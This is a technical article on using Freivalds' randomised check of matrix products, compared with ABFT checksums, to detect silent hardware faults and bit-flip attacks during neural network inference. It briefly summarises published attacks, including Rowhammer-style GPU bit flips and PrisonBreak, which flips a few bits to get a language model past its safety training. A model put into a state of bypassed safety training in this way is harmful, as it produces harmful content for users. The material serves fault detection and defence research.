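# Freivalds-style randomised checks on matrix products as a detector of hardware faults and bit-flip attacks in neural network inference

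## Matrix products, hardware faults and bit-flip attacks in model inference

Freivalds' check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, is a randomised test of whether a matrix product is correct. Given two matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the test picks a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br), which takes far less arithmetic than recomputing AB. Most of the arithmetic in running a neural network is matrix multiplication, so the check is an obvious candidate for detecting chip errors or tampering with the machine during inference.

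The check's mathematical guarantee holds under conditions that deployed hardware may not meet. The arithmetic must be exact, the matrices must be the intended ones, an attacker must be unable to predict the random vector r, and the checking code must work correctly. The check must also add little enough computation that operators leave it on. How much each condition matters depends on how models store and multiply numbers, and on what goes wrong in the machines that run them.

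### Linear layers and the two phases of inference

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of its trained parameters, the weights, sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a matrix of inputs X, with K numbers in each row, and multiplies it by a fixed weight matrix W with K rows and N columns:

Y = XW, where each entry is yᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁w₁ⱼ + xᵢ₂w₂ⱼ + … + xᵢₖwₖⱼ, with k = K in the last term.

The contraction length K is the number of products summed in each output entry. Activations are the numbers passed between layers. The steps between the linear layers take less computation: adding a bias, rescaling the values (normalisation), or applying a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

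If X has m rows, the product takes m × K × N multiplications, whereas adding a bias or applying ReLU processes each of the m × N outputs once. Because K is large, these products dominate inference, the running of a trained model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026), a study of how errors spread through language models, gives the example of a layer in Google's Gemma-7B that maps 24,576 inputs to 3,072 outputs. The layer's W holds about 75 million weights, and every output entry is a sum of 24,576 products. Attention, the step that lets a language model relate each piece of text to earlier ones, also multiplies matrices, but both factors there are activations and change with every request.

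A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, so X has one row per prompt token and the layer multiplies a matrix by a matrix. With a 1,000-token prompt, the Gemma layer above does about 75 billion multiplications and uses each weight a thousand times. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. For a single user, X now has only one row, so the layer multiplies a vector by a matrix. This takes only 75 million multiplications, but the chip still has to fetch all 75 million weights from memory. Fetching the weights limits the speed, which affects how much time is added by any check that has to read W again. Servers often stack the current tokens of many users into one X, which gives it more rows. Between steps, the model keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, so it doesn't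 have to reprocess the prompt for every token.

### Number formats and the size of a flipped bit

The damage from one wrong bit depends on the number's format. Quantised models store their weights as small integers, usually int8 (eight-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127), with a scale factor that converts them back to real values. Hardware multiplies int8 weights by int8 activations and adds the products in int32, which holds whole numbers up to about 2.1 billion in either direction, because the sum would overflow eight bits.

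The other common formats are floating-point, which work like scientific notation: a sign bit, an exponent that sets the magnitude, and a mantissa that holds the digits. A float32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. A float16 has 5 and 10. The bfloat16 format, which many language models use, has 8 and 7, so it covers the range of float32 with much coarser digits. A bfloat16 with sign s, exponent field e and mantissa field f normally stands for (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f/128). For 0.75 the fields are s = 0, e = 126 and f = 64. Single flips do this to it:

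| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| sign | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |
| highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 1000000 | about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
| highest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | about 0.754 |

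Most trained weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their highest exponent bit is 0. In float32, flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. If the weight is 1.5, however, the flip fills the exponent with ones and the result is "not a number" (NaN). *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) incorrectly gives about 3.1 × 10³⁸ for that case. Float16 has a shorter exponent, so the same flip multiplies a weight by only 2¹⁶, turning 0.75 into 49,152.

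In int8, a single bit flip changes a value by between one step, if it hits the lowest bit, and 128 steps, if it hits the sign bit. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 85 that becomes −43 when its sign bit flips.

Experiments mostly agree with this arithmetic. Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers first for how well a model recovers from a flip, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. When they flipped the highest exponent bit of a computed float16 value, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini got 62.8% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test right, against at least 80.5% for any other bit. Flips in some of those other bits gave scores above the model's fault-free 84%, so the differences among them are probably noise.

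### Four places where a fault can act

A fault can change the stored weights, the activations as they move between memory and processor, the arithmetic, or the program code, and how long the damage lasts depends on which it changes. A flipped bit in the weight matrix W affects every answer until someone reloads the model. A flipped activation affects only one pass through the network, unless it reaches the key-value cache, where it stays for the rest of the conversation. An arithmetic fault, in which a multiplier or adder returns the wrong result from the right operands, can be a transient disturbance that never recurs or a permanent defect that repeatedly corrupts the same operation. Altered code also persists, and can cause every model that uses it to follow the wrong execution path.

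Huang and colleagues compared flips in freshly computed values with flips in weights by injecting one bit flip per trial into three open models, on thirteen tasks. When the flip hit a computed value while Phi-3.5-mini was producing its first answer token, BoolQ accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.4%. A weight flip at the same moment lowered accuracy by less than one point. On HumanEval, where the model has to write a whole program, weight flips did more damage. Flips in computed values during prompt processing lowered the three-model average from 42.4% to 40.2%, and flips in weights lowered it to 38.2%, since a bad weight keeps distorting each token that follows. Their "computation faults" are flips in a layer's output just after it is computed, so the experiment does not separate broken arithmetic from corrupted activations.

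Some activation faults occur outside the matrix products. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) studies faults in the activation functions and describes an earlier attack on microcontrollers that forced ReLU to output zero whatever its input. A test of Y = XW cannot detect these faults, because the product before the fault is correct and the one after it is computed correctly from wrong inputs.

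### Silent data corruption

Most hardware errors are harmless or cause a crash or an error report. The rest are silent data corruption, in which the hardware returns a wrong result without warning. Its causes include ageing parts and manufacturing defects. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, argue that too many defective chips pass the factory tests.

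*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors at Meta, says operators of large fleets have reported that about one processor in a thousand has defects that silently corrupt data. It adds that nobody has published the share of program runs that come out corrupted, which is the rate that would matter most here. The public figures for AI hardware come from training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that silent corruption disrupted Google's Gemini runs every one to two weeks and that Meta counted six incidents in a 54-day run. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues), which draws on production training at ByteDance, finds that operators often cannot tell such a fault from a software bug. Meta (2025) treats inference as exposed to the same problem, but comparable counts for inference do not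 seem to exist. A single wrong answer to a user is much harder to notice than a fault in training, where someone watches the loss curve.

The form of the corrupted values is better known, at least in simulation. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study from NVIDIA, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. They recorded what 63 small test programs wrote to memory. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption. Of some 600 million corrupted values, 51% had turned into zero. Only 1% had become infinite or NaN, so software that screens for these would miss nearly all the corrupted values. The rest looked like ordinary numbers, with errors more often in their low bits than in their exponents. Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of these ordinary-looking values.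 Faults in control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of one GPU processing unit's output.

These results cover one class of defect in one design, but they suggest that the usual experiment, which flips one random bit in one number, does not represent a GPU with broken logic well. Some real faults will be much easier to detect than a single flipped bit because they destroy whole blocks of output, and others will be hard to detect because they change only the last few digits.

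### Bit-flip attacks

A bit-flip attack differs from an accidental fault mainly in that an attacker chooses which bits to change in order to alter a model's output. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports the effect on the image classifier ResNet-50 of reversing each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a compiled copy of OpenBLAS, a common library of matrix routines. Conditional jumps are the instructions that decide which code runs next. Only 85 of the reversals lowered the model's accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. A fault that reversed a random jump would therefore lower accuracy without a crash or timeout about once in 1,800 tries, while an attacker who knew the 85 jumps would need to reverse only one of them. These counts come from one build and one model, and many of the harmless jumps are presumably in routines that ResNet-50 never calls.

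Weights show a similar gap. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random flips in the int8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three bits in every ten thousand. The model broke down badly in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped one int8 weight bit at a time, choosing the bits with published search methods. In Mistral-7B, the most damaging method picked 64 bits, and 62 of them each cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at least half. In Llama-2-7B, the same method's picks almost always reduced accuracy by between a tenth and a half. In Gemma-2-2B, none of its picks did noticeable harm, though another method found three bits that each halved the score. One flipped bit can therefore be enough to cause serious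 damage, but the effect varies widely between models, and nobody has yet explained why. The same flips also damaged image-and-text models built on Llama-2 and Mistral, without a new search.

Those flips were simulated. Whether an attacker can produce them in a real machine depends largely on Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that lets one program disturb bits belonging to another. Until 2025, Rowhammer had been demonstrated only on ordinary computer memory, including memory shared with graphics processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips in the memory of a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight, but a single flip in the highest exponent bit of a float16 weight was enough to push each of five image classifiers below 1% accuracy, in one case from 80% to 0.1%. Turning on the card's error correction, which stores extra bits so that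 the memory can repair any single flip, stopped this attack but slowed inference by up to 10%.

That remedy worked for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) induced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four workstation GPUs with error correction off, compared with GPUHammer's 16. With correction on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disabled the card until a reset. More rarely, three bits flipped together and the correction circuit produced a wrong value without reporting an error. The team used the flips to crash GPUs and to take control of the host computer, not to alter a model. Control of the host may matter more for checking, because an attacker who has it can presumably change the checker as well. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, neither NVIDIA nor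 the researchers saw flips in cards with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in most data-centre GPUs. For the affected cards, the researchers expect no complete fix without new hardware.

Quantisation limits how far a bit flip can move an int8 weight, but quantised models keep a few small sets of parameters, such as biases and normalisation weights, in int32 or floating point. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on these parameters. In the image classifier ResNet18, a random flip in one of them reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in the int8 weights did not reduce it. In simulation, the attacks reduced six image and audio classifiers and four language models to the level of random guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, with a median of 24 flips or fewer.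 On a real server, the median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. Biases and normalisation weights are not entries of W, so such an attack can ruin a model while every product XW remains correct.

*TFL* (2026), a paper on attacks against language models, describes two earlier attacks that are harder to notice than those that reduce a model to guessing. PrisonBreak needed fewer than 25 bit flips to get a model past its safety training, so that it produced harmful content on request. SilentStriker made a model's answers wrong while leaving its prose fluent.

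## Freivalds' randomised check of a matrix product

### Result checkers

Result checking tests a program's output against a relation it must satisfy, without looking at how the program computed it. It can therefore catch a wrong matrix product whether the error came from a software bug, a broken multiplier or a flipped bit. The general theory came from Manuel Blum, and its journal version is *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995).

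Blum's definition, which Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate, starts from a computational problem, such as multiplying two matrices, and a program P that should solve it. A checker is a randomised algorithm that takes P, one input I and a confidence parameter k. It may run P on other inputs too. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P gives the right answer on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
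- If P gives a wrong answer on I, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either verdict. It also allows a trivial checker that solves the problem again with a trusted program and compares the answers. Kompella and Adleman therefore call a checker useful only if it runs much faster than any program for the problem. Such a checker certifies one particular answer, covering the software, hardware and operating system together. It still works if someone replaces P with a faster program, which matters for matrix multiplication. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* introduces checkers alongside Strassen's fast multiplication method because efficient code tends to be complicated and therefore more likely to have bugs.

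Freivalds' check never reruns the multiplication program, because its result depends only on A, B, the claimed product C and the random vector. This makes it simpler than checkers that have to run the suspect program many times. For example, to test a claimed value of aᵇ modulo m, Kompella and Adleman's checker picks a random exponent f and tests whether the program's answers for aᵇ and aᶠ multiply to its answer for aᵇ⁺ᶠ. This works only if the program is right on most exponents, so the checker has to establish that first.

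### The procedure and the lemma

Let A have m rows and K columns, let B have K rows and N columns, and let C be the claimed m × N product. Choose a finite set S of at least two numbers, for instance {0, 1}. One round of the check then runs as follows:

1. Draw a check vector r with N entries, each independently and uniformly from S.
2. Compute Br, a vector with K entries.
3. Multiply that vector by A to get A(Br), which has m entries.
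4. Compute Cr, which also has m entries.
5. Accept C if Cr and A(Br) agree in every entry, and reject it otherwise.

The check computes A(Br) instead of (AB)r, which gives the same vector using only two matrix-vector products and without forming AB. If D = C − AB is the error in the claimed product C, the residual is Cr − A(Br) = Dr. When C is correct, D is zero, so Dr is zero for every r and the check always passes. A rejection therefore proves that C is wrong, but an acceptance is only evidence that C is right.

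The strength of that evidence comes from a short lemma. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, which describes a system for checking the matrix products that an untrusted GPU returns, state it for a general set S:

**Lemma.** If D is not zero and the entries of r are independent and uniform over a finite subset S of a field, then Dr = 0 with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

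A field is a number system that allows division by anything except zero. The real numbers form a field, and so do the integers modulo a prime.

To prove the lemma, pick any nonzero entry of D and call it dᵢⱼ. Entry i of the vector Dr is

(Dr)ᵢ = dᵢⱼrⱼ + q,

where q collects the contributions of all the other entries in row i. Now draw every entry of r except rⱼ. This fixes q. The right-hand side can be zero only if rⱼ = −q/dᵢⱼ, and in a field that is a single value. The entry rⱼ still has |S| equally likely values, and at most one of them is the bad one. The chance that (Dr)ᵢ = 0 is therefore at most 1/|S| for every choice of the other entries, so it is at most 1/|S| overall. Dr cannot be zero unless its entry i is zero, which completes the proof.

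The bound does not depend on the size of the matrices, the size of the error or the number of wrong entries. In exact arithmetic, the same guarantee covers a flip in the lowest bit of one output and a flip that makes the output very large. The arrangement of the wrong entries does affect the exact probability. If S is a whole field of p elements, a wrong product passes with probability exactly 1/pᵗ, where t is the rank of D (the number of linearly independent rows). A single wrong entry has rank 1, and so does an entire wrong column, because the check multiplies every error in that column by the same rⱼ. Errors scattered irregularly over a large block usually have a high rank, so one round is almost certain to catch them.

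### A worked example

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The correct product is AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose one bit flips in the stored result and turns 43 (binary 101011) into 47 (binary 101111). The claimed product is now C = [[19, 22], [47, 50]], and the error D has a single nonzero entry, a 4 in the second row and first column. There are four possible 0/1 check vectors:

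| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Residual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 47) | (0, 4) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 97) | (0, 4) | reject |

The residual is (0, 4r₁), so the check misses the error exactly when r₁ = 0. That happens for two of the four vectors, which matches the lemma's bound of 1/2. If the entries were drawn from the digits 0 to 9 instead, the check would miss the error one time in ten.

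In both rejections the second entry of the residual is nonzero, and the wrong entry of C is in the second row. In general, a nonzero residual entry means that the corresponding row of C contains an error. Gąsieniec, Levcopoulos and colleagues (2016) point out in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* that each row with an error produces a nonzero residual entry with probability at least 1/2, and they use this to find and repair the wrong entries.

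### Soundness error and repeated rounds

The soundness error of a check is the probability that it accepts a wrong product. For one round, this is at most 1/|S|. Running k rounds with independent check vectors and accepting C only if every round passes reduces the bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. In exact arithmetic, a correct product passes every round, so extra rounds never cause a false alarm.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) spells out what independence between rounds requires for 0/1 vectors. All three matrices must be final before the first round, and each round must use a fresh vector. The bound of 1/2 then applies to every round regardless of earlier results, even if someone chose how to proceed after seeing them.

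A designer can lower the soundness error by running more rounds or by enlarging S. Twenty rounds with 0/1 vectors bring it below one in a million. Tramèr and Boneh work modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, where a single round with entries drawn from the whole field misses a given error with probability at most about 1 in 16.8 million. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a cryptography paper, uses three rounds over a much larger field to bring the soundness error below 1/2¹⁸². Over the real numbers, check vectors with Gaussian entries would miss a given error with probability zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding removes this guarantee.

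The chance that an accepted product is wrong depends on how often errors occur as well as on the soundness error. If a machine gets one product in a million wrong, even a single 0/1 round leaves at most about one wrong product in every two million accepted. No such base rate can be assumed for an attacker, so the soundness error itself has to be small. Over Q checks, the chance that any wrong product passes is at most Q times the soundness error, and *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* includes this factor in its security bound. A soundness error of one in 16.8 million is tiny for one product, but much less reassuring for a service that has to withstand billions of attempts.

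### The operation count

For square n × n matrices, each of the three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications, so one round takes about 3n², compared with n³ for computing the product the ordinary way. At n = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications compared with 69 billion. With 0/1 vectors, the products Br and Cr need only additions, which slightly reduces the computation.

For rectangular matrices, one round of the check takes KN + mK + mN multiplications, compared with mKN for the product itself. For the Gemma-7B layer and a 1,000-token prompt, that is about 103 million multiplications, some 730 times fewer than the product takes. When X has only one row, as in token-by-token generation for a single user, the check saves nothing, because it takes 75.53 million multiplications and the product takes 75.50 million. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a system for delegating a language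 model's matrix-vector products to an untrusted machine, makes the same point about the basic check.

Nearly all of the check's computation in the one-row case comes from multiplying the weight matrix by the check vector. The weights don't change between requests, so Tramèr and Boneh do this multiplication once, in advance, and store the result. The check on the Gemma layer then takes 27,648 multiplications per token, one for each input and output. Wasserman and Blum had earlier prepared the random part in advance in *Software reliability via run time result checking* (1997), using "stored randomness" to check linear transformations of real numbers, such as the Fourier transform.

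The running time of the basic check depends on memory reads as well as multiplications. Each round has to read all three matrices from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic on a real machine.

### The role of randomness

Any single fixed check vector misses some errors. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives an example in which A and B are both the identity matrix and the claimed product is C = [[0, 1], [0, 1]]. The first row of the error D is (−1, 1) and the second is zero. With r = (1, 1) the two wrong entries cancel, so the check accepts C, while r = (1, 0) reveals the error. A fixed set of vectors catches every error only if it contains n linearly independent vectors, because otherwise some nonzero D sends them all to zero. Checking n vectors takes as much computation as multiplying the matrices again.

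Any single 0/1 vector r misses some errors, but at least half of the possible vectors detect any given error. A check with r drawn uniformly at random therefore detects any error with probability at least 1/2. This holds even for an error that an attacker chose, provided that the attacker chose it without knowing r.

Choosing a random 0/1 vector takes n random bits, but a 1993 algorithm by Kimbrel and Sinha, listed in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024), needs only about log₂ n. It uses vectors of the form r = (1, t, t², …, tⁿ⁻¹), so the only random choice is the number t. Multiplying a nonzero row of the error matrix D by this vector gives a nonzero polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, which has at most n − 1 roots. A t chosen at random from a set of 2n values therefore misses the error less than half the time.

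For integer matrices with entries of limited size, even t need not be random, because the terms of the polynomial cannot cancel if t is large enough compared with the largest possible error. But tⁿ⁻¹ has about n times as many digits as t, and when Bennett and colleagues count the work of handling those digits, the running time is back to n³. Gąsieniec and colleagues object to earlier methods that use exponentially large numbers for much the same reason.

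Deterministic checks need much less computation when C has few wrong entries. If there are at most about n of them, a 2018 algorithm by Marvin Künnemann verifies the product in roughly n² steps. Bennett and colleagues extended this to denser errors. They use the fact that if D has at most t nonzero entries, some nonzero row or column has at most √t of them. They then multiply the matrices by a fixed matrix from coding theory that never maps a nonzero vector with so few nonzero entries to zero. This is faster than recomputing the product as long as the number of errors grows more slowly than n². A single flipped bit in C meets that condition, but the control-logic faults that Tung and colleagues simulated may well not, because they often corrupted whole blocks of output. An operator usually can't know in advance which kind of fault to expect.

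### Deterministic verification in general

For decades, it was an open question whether a deterministic check could be fast for arbitrary errors. The natural benchmark is the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest power for which some algorithm multiplies n × n matrices in about n^ω operations. Bennett and colleagues showed that one broad family of deterministic methods cannot be faster than this. These methods multiply AB − C by fixed matrices on the left and right, test whether the result is zero, and compute each such test separately.

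Chen's theorem, from November 2026, extends beyond one family to every deterministic algorithm that works with exact real numbers and correctly decides whether AB = C for all inputs. Any such algorithm needs at least on the order of n^ω steps, counting each arithmetic operation or comparison as one step. Recomputing the product and comparing it with C achieves essentially the same exponent, so a deterministic check that is always correct takes about as much computation as repeating the multiplication. Generative AI developed the core of the proof.

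The proof turns a fast verifier into a fast way of multiplying. Change A slightly to A + tU and B to B + sV, where t and s are small numbers and U and V are any two matrices. The product becomes

(A + tU)(B + sV) = AB + tUB + sAV + tsUV.

The last term depends on both changes, and its coefficient is UV, the product of two arbitrary matrices. Any computation that tracks how the correct product changes when both inputs change therefore contains a matrix multiplication. A verifier only outputs yes or no, but when it outputs yes, the quantities it found to be zero must determine the correct product, or it would also accept wrong ones nearby. Chen combines the squares of those quantities into one function that has its minimum at the correct product. After a small perturbation that makes the minimum differentiable, the UV term can be recovered to any desired accuracy. This takes at most 30 times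 as many multiplications as the verifier took steps.

Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof on 24 November that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The upper bound had come on 2 October, and Shpilka (2026) wrote it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Go Check Yourself (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, and it passed two separate checking programs. With ω = 9/4, Chen's theorem implies that deterministic verification needs on the order of n^(9/4) steps, while Freivalds' check needs on the order of n².

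That gap is modest in practice. At n = 10,000, n^(9/4) is only ten times n², before constant factors. In a data centre, the reduction in work that matters is relative to the ordinary n³ method, and it is more than three thousandfold at that size. Chen's result also leaves open the case of arithmetic modulo a fixed prime, which is directly relevant to neural networks because Tramèr and Boneh use it. Nobody has proved a general lower bound of this kind for that case, so a fast deterministic check remains possible in principle.

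### The premises of the lemma

The lemma is a theorem, so any failure of Freivalds' check in practice has to come from a premise that does not hold. There are four:

- **Exact field arithmetic.** The proof treats (AB)r and A(Br) as equal and divides by dᵢⱼ. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* notes that its version of the proof assumes "infinite" precision. Floating-point rounding breaks the equality. Integers that wrap around at 2³² keep the equality but do not form a field. A flip of the top bit changes such an integer by 2³¹, and multiplying 2³¹ by any even number gives zero. The check then misses that error half the time, however large S is.
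- **The intended operands.** The check compares C with the product of whichever A and B it reads. If a weight in B changed before both the multiplication and the check, C is the correct product of the wrong matrices and passes. The later steps of the computation also have to use the same C that passed. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* adds explicit safeguards for both, because otherwise its system could verify one product and then use another.
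- **A check vector independent of the error.** The proof holds D fixed and then draws rⱼ. Anyone who learns r before C is final can choose an error that r cannot detect, such as the cancelling pair in Chen's example. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* therefore freezes the claimed product before it derives the random vector. A hardware defect normally produces its errors without regard to r, so this premise matters mainly for deliberate attacks.
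- **A correct comparison.** The processor has to compute Br, A(Br) and Cr correctly and then compare them correctly. If a fault makes the comparison always come out equal, the check accepts every product, and neither a larger S nor more rounds will help.

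## Fixed checksums compared with random check vectors

Most published fault detection for neural networks uses algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which adds checksums, usually plain sums of rows or columns, to the two factors and tests whether the product preserves them. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) calls ABFT the state of the art for protecting the matrix products in linear layers. Some defences, such as RADAR, instead check the stored weights against checksums computed with a secret key, but this tests an operand and not the product. ABFT and Freivalds' check test the same identity and differ mainly in the check vector, which is fixed in ABFT and random in Freivalds' check.

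### Checksum rows and columns

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, introduced the method for arrays of many small processors. Their scheme adds a row to A that holds the sum of each column, and a column to B that holds the sum of each row. If e is a column of ones and eᵀ is the same vector written as a row, the extended factors are A with eᵀA underneath and B with Be on its right. Their product has four parts:

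| | |
|---|---|
| AB | ABe |
| eᵀAB | eᵀABe |

For the matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] from the earlier example, the extended product is [[19, 22, 41], [43, 50, 93], [62, 72, 134]]. The top-left 2 × 2 block is the ordinary product. The last column should match its row sums, and the last row should match its column sums.

Suppose a fault again turns 43 into 47. The second row now sums to 97 instead of 93, and the first column to 66 instead of 62. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and subtracting the excess of 4 restores the right value. Freivalds' check with one vector would identify only the row.

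Huang and Abraham prove that two different checksum matrices of the same size always differ in at least four entries, which is why the scheme can correct any single error. Four or more errors can go undetected if they form a loop, a closed path that moves alternately along rows and columns. In an n × n matrix, any 2n wrong entries contain a loop, so the work must be split among at least n²/(2n − 1) processors, or about n/2, for the checksums to catch every failure of a single processor. The large blocks of wrong output that Tung and colleagues saw in their simulations would easily contain loops, but the errors would go undetected only if they also cancelled numerically.

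### One-sided and single-number checksums

Detecting an error takes less computation than locating it. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two lighter versions of ABFT. A one-sided checksum covers only the rows or only the columns. The row version compares Ce with A(Be), where e is the all-ones vector, which is Freivalds' check with r fixed to e. The column version compares eᵀC with (eᵀA)B, the same check applied from the left. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) treats a 0/1 check vector as a selection of columns, so a random 0/1 vector adds up a random subset of the columns and the all-ones vector adds up all of them.

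The single-number version, also called the matrix sum deviation, compares the total of all entries in C with (eᵀA)(Be). In the example this is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. Once the sums are ready, the prediction takes only K multiplications, but errors anywhere in the matrix can cancel each other. In floating point, the total also accumulates rounding errors from every row. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, found that this accumulated rounding error hid every sign and mantissa flip in his tests, whereas comparing the same sums row by row exposed most single sign flips.

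Other versions add a second fixed vector. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes the usual pair, an all-ones vector for detection and the vector (1, 2, 3, …, N) for location. A single error of size d in column j changes the first checksum by d and the second by jd, so dividing the second change by the first gives the column number. The second vector also catches many, but not all, of the errors that cancel in a plain sum. For example, errors of 1, −2 and 1 in the first three columns of a row leave both checksums unchanged.

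### Errors that cancel

Take the correct product again and suppose that two entries in its second row are wrong. The 43 has become 42 and the 50 has become 51, each through a flip of its lowest bit. The row still sums to 93, so the all-ones check accepts it. For a general check vector the residual is (0, r₂ − r₁), which is nonzero for r = (0, 1) and r = (1, 0), so half of the 0/1 vectors expose the error. The column sums also expose it, because they are now 61 and 73 instead of 62 and 72. The last product in this table has a loop of four errors, which passes every all-ones test:

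| Claimed product | Row sums | Row and column sums | Single total | 0/1 vectors that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[19, 22], [47, 50]] | reject | reject | reject | 2 of 4 |
| [[19, 22], [42, 51]] | accept | reject | accept | 2 of 4 |
| [[20, 21], [42, 51]] | accept | accept | accept | 2 of 4 |

A memory fault can produce errors that cancel in both the row and column sums. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example in which a memory-addressing fault swaps the two columns of a product. A swap never changes the row sums, so the one-sided row check always misses it. In the example both columns add up to 12, so the column check misses it too. The column check would catch a swap of columns with different sums, so the two-sided scheme is less exposed to this fault than the example suggests.

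A check with the all-ones vector misses every error matrix whose rows each sum to zero, and repeating it with the same vector gives the same result. Ji and colleagues point out that no error pattern is certain to go undetected when each check uses a fresh random vector.

This difference hardly matters for one accidental fault. In exact arithmetic, a single wrong entry always changes its row sum, so the all-ones check catches it, while one round with a random 0/1 vector can miss it half the time. Two accidental flips at random bits in a 1,000-row matrix of int32 outputs cancel in the row sums only if they land in the same row, at the same bit position and in opposite directions, which happens about once in 64,000 cases. A random check vector needs entries from a large set, or many rounds, to achieve a lower miss rate.

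Fixed check vectors are riskier when one fault causes many related errors. Suppose the hardware misreads one entry of A by an amount δ while it computes a row of C. The errors in that row are δ times a row of B, and they cancel in the all-ones check if that row of B sums to zero. A permanent defect could then pass this check on every run, whereas each new random vector gives another chance of catching it.

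Errors chosen by an attacker are a greater problem, because an all-ones check vector is not secret. A vector drawn at random once and then reused, as in a precomputed check, offers intermediate protection. Accidental faults are still independent of the vector, but it protects against an attacker only while it stays secret.

### How similar the two methods are

Prata and Silva (1999), in *Algorithm Based Fault Tolerance versus Result-Checking for Matrix Computations*, injected errors into matrix programs that used either fixed checksums (algorithm-based fault tolerance) or random check vectors (result checking). The two methods detected nearly the same proportion of errors, but result checking generally slowed the programs less and did not depend on the algorithm that produced the answer. Prata and Silva knew of no earlier test of result checking with injected faults.

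Turmon, Granat and colleagues (2003) expressed both methods in one form in *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*. They worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on commercial computers for use in space, where radiation flips bits. Their tests multiply both sides of a matrix equation by a "probe vector" w, and the choice of w determines whether the test is Freivalds' check or ABFT. For matrix operations, they set every entry of w to one. On 64 × 64 matrices in double precision, the best of these tests caught well over 99% of the injected faults that changed a number by more than one part in ten billion. About 30% of the faults were smaller than that.

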